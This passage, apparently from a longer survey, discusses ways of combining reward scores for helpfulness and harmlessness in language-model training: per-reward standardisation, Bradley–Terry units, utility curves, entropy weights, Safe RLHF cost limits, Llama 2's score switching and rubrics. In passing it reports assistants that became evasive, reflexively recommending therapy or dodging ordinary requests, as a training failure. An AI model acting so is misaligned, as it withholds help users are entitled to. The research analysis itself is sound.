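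Standardising is easier to justify when the spread is mostly noise. In a simulation, Ichihara and colleagues gave a learner 50 options and three rewards that tracked the same underlying values, with random errors whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1. They also made one of the rewards partly oppose another. GRPO learned little or only slowly from the two more precise rewards because the noisiest one dominated them, while MO-GRPO learned from all three. An attribute that raters score erratically could dominate the others in the same way. However, standardising treats real differences the same way as errors, so it would also shrink an attribute on which outputs truly vary a lot.

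*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to standardise each reward separately. Suppose each group has two outputs, scored on two pass-or-fail checks. In the first group, one output passes neither check and the other passes one. In the second, one passes neither and the other passes both. GRPO converts the scores in both groups to −0.71 and +0.71, so an output that passes both checks gets no higher a score than one that passes a single check. GDPO also gives the first group −0.71 and +0.71, but gives the second −1.41 and +1.41. It then standardises the results again across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

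The gains in their tests were moderate. When they trained a small model to use software tools, its accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also trained three models to solve maths problems correctly without writing too much, and gave each five tests. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in 4 and equal in 1, and it produced fewer overlong outputs in all 15. Other papers also use GDPO, including *Decomposer* (2026), which is about turning written music into computer programs.

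Most of the rewards in these tests were pass-or-fail, but MO-GRPO and GDPO both have a weakness that appears with graded scores from human raters. Suppose a model writes four outputs, A, B, C and D. D is the most helpful, but it contains either a rude remark or a recipe for a bomb.

| | A, B and C (each) | D with a rude remark | D with a bomb recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 4 | 4 |
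| Harmlessness | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of the scores | 6 | 7: D is best | 4: D is worst |
| Sum after standardising each attribute | 0 | 0: all four tie | 0: all four tie |

When three outputs have the same score and a fourth scores lower, the standardised scores are always 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, however large the gap. The bomb recipe therefore lowers D's combined score by exactly as much as the rude remark does, and in both cases D's lead in helpfulness cancels the penalty. This can't happen with a pass-or-fail reward, because every failure is the same size.

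Even carefully chosen weights may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues wanted one of their maths models to prioritise accuracy over brevity, so they lowered the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong outputs on a hard competition test changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed the model's behaviour. Writing less is easier to learn than solving harder problems, and the model learned it first at almost any weight. Effective weights describe how much each attribute influences a given set of totals, but they don't predict which attributes a model can easily improve.

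Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded brevity only in correct solutions. On the same test, accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong outputs rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The combined reward is then no longer a simple weighted sum, because the value of brevity depends on whether the solution is correct.

### The unit hidden in Bradley–Terry scores

Adding Bradley–Terry scores for help and harm treats a difference in help as equal to a difference in harm whenever raters notice both equally often. The two scores may seem to share a unit because, in both, a gap of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time.

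Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, used the smallest difference a person can notice as his unit of sensation. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone calculated the distance between two items from how often people judge one to exceed the other, and he soon applied the method to opinions, which have no physical measure. He assumed that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next. In the simplest version of his theory, the amount of variation is the same for every item.

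That assumption is doubtful when the items belong to different attributes. Let d be the difference that raters perceive between two outputs, and let f be the size of the fluctuations. In the Bradley–Terry version, the probability of choosing the output with more of the attribute is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/f}}$$

The gap between the two scores is therefore d/f, not d. Suppose raters judge harm consistently, with an f of 0.5, and help inconsistently, with an f of 2. A perceived difference of 1 then becomes a score gap of 2 for harm, where raters pick the higher-scoring output 88% of the time, and a gap of 0.5 for help, where they pick it 62% of the time. Adding the scores gives harm four times the weight of help per unit of perceived difference. So even if raters perceive harm and help on one scale of intensity, Bradley–Terry scores don't preserve that scale.

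The sum does have an exact meaning. Suppose one rater picks the more helpful of two outputs, another independently picks the less harmful, and we count only the times they pick the same output. The odds that they agree on A and not on B are

$$e^{(\text{A's lead in help})}\times e^{(\text{A's lead in harmlessness})} = e^{(\text{A's lead in the sum})}$$

If output A scores 1 higher than output B on helpfulness and 2 lower on harmlessness, B has the higher total. The odds that a helpfulness rater and a harmlessness rater would agree on A rather than B are then about 0.37 to 1. The total predicts which output the two raters would agree on, but it doesn't measure how much either of them cares.

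Agreement among raters can be a poor guide to how much a difference matters. Nearly everyone will notice a spelling mistake, so it can produce a large score gap, but few will notice a wrong dose in a confident paragraph about medicine, so that gap will be close to zero. A 50–50 split may mean that nobody sees a difference, or that half the raters strongly prefer one output and half strongly prefer the other. A rude remark and a bomb recipe may both lose to a harmless output almost every time, and those choices don't show which is worse. Adding the scores is safer when the same people judge both attributes with about the same consistency, and when the differences they notice most often are the ones that matter most.

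A developer also loses the unit by combining reward models without checking how each one uses the Bradley–Terry formula. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that score gaps between better and worse outputs were about 4 to 10 for a reward model called Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If a developer simply added the two models' scores, ArmoRM would barely affect the result. But ArmoRM's training multiplied its totals by a factor, initially 100, before putting them into the formula. That factor may explain most of the difference, and multiplying ArmoRM's totals by the factor's final value would put them back in Bradley–Terry units.

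### Making low scores count for more

A plain sum gives an extra point the same weight whether an output is already excellent or dangerously bad. Some researchers therefore transform each score before adding it, so that gains count for more when the score is low.

In 2024, Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed the log-sigmoid transformation in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. It subtracts a reference score for the same prompt from the output's score, converts the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and takes the logarithm. Adding the logarithms for each attribute amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so if the attributes are independent, an output's total depends on its chance of beating the reference on all of them. Because probabilities have a true zero, this is a version of the weighted product.

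Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a different curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe someone who values each extra loaf of bread less than the last, and values the first crumbs enormously. In the version that worked best, the researchers left helpfulness alone and transformed the harmlessness score r like this:

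$$f(r) = \begin{cases}\ln(1+r) & \text{if } r>0\\ 2r & \text{if } r\le 0\end{cases}$$

The table shows how much one extra unit of harmlessness adds to the total under each method. For the log-sigmoid transformation, the reference score is 0.

| Change in score | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid | Inada version |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −3 to −2 | 1 | 0.92 | 2 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| From 3 to 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

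Both curves make the exchange rate between attributes depend on the attributes' scores, which many people would want for safety. But the curves need a meaningful zero, and Bradley–Terry scores don't have one. A harmlessness score of 0 may indicate a safe output for one prompt and a dangerous one for another, because each prompt's scores can be shifted by a different constant. The log-sigmoid transformation avoids this problem by subtracting a reference score, which cancels the constant, but the Inada version still has it because its threshold is fixed at 0.

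Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained reward models on people's choices in Anthropic's public collection and used those models to train a small assistant. An AI judge then compared it with an assistant trained on the plain sum of the scores. The new assistant won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties and 52% of the helpfulness ones. Because 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, it won about 34% of all of them and lost about 11%. When the researchers kept the logarithm but stopped doubling negative scores, the assistant became evasive and won only 7% of the untied helpfulness comparisons.

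Another result, in their appendix, casts doubt on these figures. There they transform helpfulness instead, with many different settings. Two of the settings amount to adding a constant to every helpfulness score. A constant doesn't change which output has the higher total, so these assistants should have been about as good as the one trained on the plain sum. With 3 added, the assistant won 75% of untied harmlessness comparisons and 52% of untied helpfulness comparisons, the same as the main result. With 5 added, it won 47% and 57% respectively. Chance differences between training runs, or some side effect of the constant on training, can evidently be as large as the benefit they attribute to the curve.

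### Weights from the spread of the scores

Li, Chen and colleagues set weights without using any choices. Their measure is entropy, which is highest when an attribute's scores are spread evenly over all the points of the scale and zero when every output gets the same score:

$$H = -\sum_z p_z \ln p_z$$

Here p_z is the share of outputs that get score z. Each attribute's weight is proportional to e^(−H/2). Suppose that on one safety rule, outputs get each of five possible scores equally often, while on another rule, 90% get one score and 10% get another score. The entropies are 1.61 and 0.33, so the weights are 34% and 66%.

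Li, Chen and colleagues got the idea from a pattern in their data. They took about 70,000 pairs of outputs that people had chosen between, and had a language model, Llama 3 70B, score every output on ten safety rules, such as the prevention of discrimination. The more entropy a rule's scores had, the less often the output that people preferred had the higher score. The correlation was −0.93 over the ten rules. They suggest that high-entropy scores, which are spread more evenly, resemble random guessing.

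With these entropy weights, the reward model was 88.5% accurate on RewardBench's safety tasks, up from 85.5% with equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of five groups of tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base language model, entropy weights scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. But random weights also beat equal weights on that model, averaging 80.6%, so the gain over equal weights there is weak evidence for entropy weighting.

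Entropy measures how scores are distributed, not whether they are accurate. A rule that gave every output the same score would get the largest possible weight, even though it couldn't distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Li, Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that training would give a high-entropy rule almost no weight, but the proof assumes that such a rule doesn't score better outputs higher than worse ones. Scores can be spread evenly and still be accurate. In HelpSteer2, correctness varies far more than coherence and correlates much more closely with helpfulness, yet entropy weights would probably favour coherence. The pattern may hold for one language model's scores on ten related safety rules but not for human ratings of unlike attributes.

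An attribute can be scored reliably without being important. A developer might be able to use entropy weights to identify which attributes a rater scores consistently, but not to decide how much helpfulness to give up for more safety.

### Who supplied the scores

Few of these experiments used people's separate scores for each attribute.

| Method | Who or what scored the attributes | Where the weights came from | How the researchers judged the result |
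|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | A search on RewardBench | RewardBench and tests of the assistant |
| ArmoRM | People and GPT-4 | Choices by people and AI models | RewardBench |
| MO-GRPO | Automatic measures (translation) | The spread within each group | GPT-4o-mini |
| GDPO | Automatic checks | The spread within each group | Automatic checks |
| Inada version | Reward models trained on people's choices | A search with an AI judge | An AI judge |
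| ENCORE | Llama 3 70B | The entropy of the scores | RewardBench's safety tasks |

The strongest evidence that summing scores can do harm comes from a readability formula that rewarded English text because it scored it as easy-to-read Japanese. Human raters would have noticed this error immediately, so summing their scores in the same way might have done less harm. But unlike formula scores, human scores are subject to halo effects and vary with the batch being rated.

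Developers could directly test how much the exchange rate matters by training several assistants on the same human scores and changing only the weights or the standardising. Raters who hadn't scored any of the training outputs would then choose between whole outputs from the different assistants. If their choices hardly changed over a wide range of weights, developers could worry much less about the exchange rate. The test should include prompts where help and harm conflict, because on most ordinary prompts the same output would win with almost any weights.

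## Training that avoids comparing attribute scores

A developer who doesn't trust any way of weighting the attributes can look for a training method that doesn't need weights. She can ask raters for one overall preference, so that they weigh the attributes themselves. She can also set a limit on harm and maximize helpfulness within it, let users choose the trade-off, or replace graded scores with a checklist.

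### One overall preference

If a rater picks the better of two outputs overall, nobody has to add a helpfulness score to a correctness score, because the rater has already weighed those qualities. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) tested whether reward models learn as much from such choices as from scores. Unlike earlier comparisons, it had both kinds of judgment for the same prompts and outputs. Raters had to choose a winner and mark it as slightly better, better or much better. All the reward models started from the same language model, and the table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

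| What the reward model learned from | Overall | Hard chat pairs | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Choices only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Choices and how strong they were | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness scores, then choices and their strength | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

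The researchers gave a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" one in training. Requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences didn't help overall (91.5). They concluded that scores and choices work about equally well if training accounts for preference strength. A further adjustment raised the last model in the table to 94.1.

The model trained on helpfulness alone performed no worse than the one trained on all five attributes, and it needed no weights for combining scores. This result doesn't show that developers can ignore how attributes compare, because HelpSteer2 treats helpfulness as overall quality. A rater who scores helpfulness has already weighed accuracy against clarity and length, and nobody can inspect how.

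Raters don't all weigh the attributes the same way. Their agreement on the stated preferences was only 0.489 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and then dropped the 22% with no clear winner. The discarded pairs probably include many where each output was better on a different attribute, and those pairs would show how raters trade one attribute against another. The prompts and outputs contained no unsafe content, so the experiment can't show how people weigh helpfulness against serious harm.

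Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did include harm in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to judge separately which output was more helpful and which was less harmful, and also collected single overall preferences for comparison. Workers agreed 69.00% of the time about helpfulness, 66.53% about safety and 61.65% about which output was better overall. Some drop is expected because two people who agree on both qualities can still disagree about which matters more. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones, which fits this explanation. However, workers had trouble keeping the two qualities apart, so the researchers wrote guides with examples, which may account for part of the higher agreement on the separate judgments.

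### Pooling choices about help and harm

Bai and colleagues also trained a single reward model on raters' choices, but they combined choices about help with separately collected choices about harm. No rater had weighed help against harm, so the model had no direct evidence of how much of one should offset the other.

Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may learn to classify the conversation first and then score outputs by the standard that fits it. Their experiments support this. When they raised the weight on choices about harm from 1 to 10, accuracy on choices about help fell by 7.4% for their smallest model but only 1.5% for their largest. A large model can apparently distinguish reasonable requests from dangerous ones well enough that the weight has little effect.

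The balance mattered more when Bai and colleagues used the reward model to train an assistant. Early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. An assistant can score very well on dangerous requests just by declining them, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Because the raters judging harm had picked the worse output of each pair, the data also contained few examples of a very good reply to a dangerous request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. Anthropic has also said that crowdworkers often reward evasive responses to unethical requests.

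The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help. This share acted as a weight, and they adjusted it after seeing how the assistant behaved.

### A limit on harm

Dai and colleagues trained the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Workers first marked each output as safe or unsafe. An output was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from child abuse to vulgar language and controversial politics. They then compared outputs for helpfulness and for harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced this way of collecting judgments, reports that predicted helpfulness did not correlate significantly with the safety label. Its workers could apparently call an output helpful even if it was dangerous.

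The researchers trained one model on the choices about helpfulness, and a second, the cost model, on the choices about harm. A limit needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, for example, gave RewardBench outputs scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and none of those numbers marks the point where an output becomes acceptable. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to supply a zero. They imagined an output exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, gave it a cost of 0, and trained the cost model as if every unsafe output had beaten it for harmfulness and every safe one had lost. The labels' part of the training treats the probability that an output with cost C is unsafe as

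$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

A cost of 0 then means a 50% chance, and a cost of −3 about 5%.

Write R for the assistant's average reward for helpfulness, C̄ for its average cost and L for the limit. Training raises

$$R - \lambda\,(\bar C - L)$$

The multiplier λ increases while the average cost is above the limit and decreases while it is below. Training therefore penalizes harm more heavily the longer the assistant exceeds the limit, and shifts toward helpfulness when the assistant is well within it.

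Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. The share of harmful outputs on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The limit doesn't account for all of the improvement, since they also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful outputs before the second and third rounds.

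They tested the limit more directly against seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the moving multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is reasonable evidence that a limit is easier to train with than a guessed weight, though they didn't try any weights between 2 and 5, and one of those might have done as well.

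### The price inside the limit

Setting a limit on cost removes the need to measure helpfulness and harmlessness in a common unit. If every cost and the limit are tripled, the same assistants meet the limit and the most helpful of them is still chosen. Only the multiplier changes, settling at a third of its old value. If training used a plain sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead, tripling the harmlessness scores could change the ranking.

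But the multiplier is itself an exchange rate. Suppose training can produce three versions of an assistant, or any blend of two of them:

| Version | Average helpfulness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | −2 |
| C | 2 | −4 |

With a limit of 0, the best choice is an even blend of A and B, with a helpfulness of 9. Moving from A to B lowers helpfulness by 2 points and harm by 4, so the multiplier settles at 0.5. If the developer tightens the limit to −3, the best choice is an even blend of B and C, with a helpfulness of 5. Moving from B to C lowers helpfulness by 6 points and harm by 2, so the multiplier settles at 3. Changing the limit has made each point of harm count six times as much against helpfulness, though the developer never set that weight herself.

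Dai and colleagues tightened their own limit in the same way, from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two. The limit, which appears in a list of training settings, reflects their comparison of help and harm.

The limit also applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every output to have a cost of 0 or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. Although the method doesn't add harm to helpfulness, averaging still adds together the harm of different outputs, so very safe outputs can make up for dangerous ones. For example, nine outputs with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 average −3, so an assistant could meet the stricter limit while producing something terrible one time in ten.

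Later work has mostly kept the limit on harm, which someone still has to set, and changed how training enforces it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and seeks a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the moving multiplier to models that take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, which should make it harder for safe outputs to offset a few dangerous ones.

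### Switching between two scores

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) uses a threshold differently, to help choose which of two scores to use for each output. Meta trained one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety, each with scores from 0 to 1. An output got its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it got its helpfulness score.

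The rule never adds the two scores, but it still compares them. Suppose a model writes three outputs for an untagged prompt:

| Output | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and safe | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Nearly useless but safe | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Useful but unsafe | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The unsafe output gets a higher reward than the useless one because the rule compares 0.14 for safety with 0.05 for helpfulness. This compares levels from two Bradley–Terry models whose zero points are unrelated. Meta then rescaled all the rewards together, which doesn't change their order. A developer could avoid this problem by ranking every output below the threshold beneath every output above it, which would give safety absolute priority up to the threshold.

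The threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe outputs in Meta's test data, although 89% of the outputs it flagged were unsafe. On an untagged prompt, the rule would reward the missed outputs for helpfulness alone.

Meta had already settled part of the comparison between safety and usefulness when it chose its training data. Its safety collection left out every pair in which a rater preferred an unsafe output to a safe one, because the researchers believed that people would prefer safer outputs. This excluded any judgment that a slightly risky but very useful output was better than a safe one.

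### Is a limit easier to defend than a price?

Defenders of limits can accept that every limit implies an exchange rate between attributes and still prefer to state the limit. A company can announce that no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations should contain dangerous instructions, and outsiders can check by counting. It would find it harder to announce how many solved homework problems make up for one poisoning. People who would never agree on that exchange rate may agree on the limit, much as drivers accept a legal blood alcohol level without agreeing on how much a safe journey is worth. Dai and colleagues add that adjusting weights by hand makes it slow to adapt a model to a new use, whereas training can find the multiplier automatically once someone has set the limit.

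This is a good argument for limits on things that people can count. It is much weaker for an average cost of −3, which means nothing to anyone who hasn't studied the cost model, or a safety score of 0.15, which is just as hard to interpret.

A limit can also lead to bad choices, whether an assistant is within it or over it. The developer in the earlier example would give up one percentage point of solved problems to avoid two harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations. With a limit of 10 harmful outputs, she would have to choose a version that solves 80% of problems with 10 harmful outputs over one that solves 79.9% with none. By her own exchange rate, the second version is better by nearly 5 points. If an assistant had 11 harmful outputs, she would have to remove one, however much helpfulness that sacrificed. She could set the limit at the point where removing another harmful output would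 sacrifice too much helpfulness, but she needs the exchange rate to find that point.

### Leaving the trade-off to the user

A developer can also train a model without settling on one exchange rate. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained copies of the same model on different rewards and then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With one copy trained for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, the mixture is

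$$\theta = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{help}} + t\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

Raising t from 0 to 1 moves the assistant from one to the other without further training. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained a single model on prompts that include the attribute weights, so a user can ask for a different balance each time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model is writing, without changing the model itself.

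These designs suit the trade-off view. The makers of a homework helper and of a tool for security researchers can start from the same model and choose different settings. They can choose by comparing the whole outputs that each setting produces, without first comparing harm with help.

The effect of the weights a user sets still depends on the scales used in training. If the developer had tripled all the harmlessness scores before training, a user who set both weights to 0.5 would get an assistant that gives harmlessness three times the weight of helpfulness. This isn't a problem for someone who tries several settings and compares the outputs, but it would mislead anyone who takes the weights literally.

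NVIDIA's SteerLM, the method behind the first HelpSteer collection, lets users request a score for each attribute instead of a weight. This avoids setting an explicit trade-off between attributes as long as the requested scores are compatible. But a user might request a correctness of 4, with no necessary detail missing, and a verbosity of 0 on a tax law question that takes three pages to answer. The model then has to miss at least one target, and its training determines which.

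The person who chooses the settings may also not be the person at risk. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison will set harmlessness to zero. A developer who offers the choice to the public would therefore probably restrict the range of settings, which gives her another limit to justify.

### Checklists with points

Recent work often replaces graded scores with a rubric, a list of criteria that an output either meets or doesn't. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had physicians write such criteria for 5,000 health conversations, each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but developers also use rubrics as rewards in training.

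Yes-or-no items solve some of the problems with graded scores. Nobody has to decide whether the steps of a scale are equal, and a judge can check whether an output mentions a drug's maximum dose without forming an opinion of its overall quality. But the items still need points. Consider a rubric for the question about the blocked drain:

| Item | Points | Output with the bleach advice | "Call a plumber" |
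|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to use a plunger | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to clean the pipe under the sink | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives the steps in a clear order | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends pouring bleach and an acid cleaner down together | −10 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 0 | 0 |

The two outputs tie, so under the rubric, ten points of plumbing advice count as much as avoiding a poisonous gas. Whoever wrote −10 may only have meant that the advice was as bad as the scale allows.

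The number of items affects the result, as do the points for each. If someone splits the plunger item into five smaller ones worth 3 points each, their total is 15 instead of 5 and the dangerous output wins, although no single item seems important. Two items that describe the same quality in different words also count that quality twice. A developer can protect the most serious items by failing any output that breaks one, whatever its other points, but those items then work as limits.

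In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues had a language model write a checklist for each instruction and weight each item by importance. An AI judge then graded how well an output met each item on a scale from 0 to 100, so the method still uses graded scores within the checklist.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. The first gave each item a fixed weight of 1.0 if it was labelled "essential", 0.7 if "important" and 0.3 if "optional", so four optional items outweighed an essential one. In the second, an AI judge read the whole rubric and gave the output a single score, with no fixed formula for combining the items. The second method worked better in the paper's medical tests, but how the AI judge weighs the items is as hard to inspect as how a human rater weighs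 qualities when giving one overall preference.
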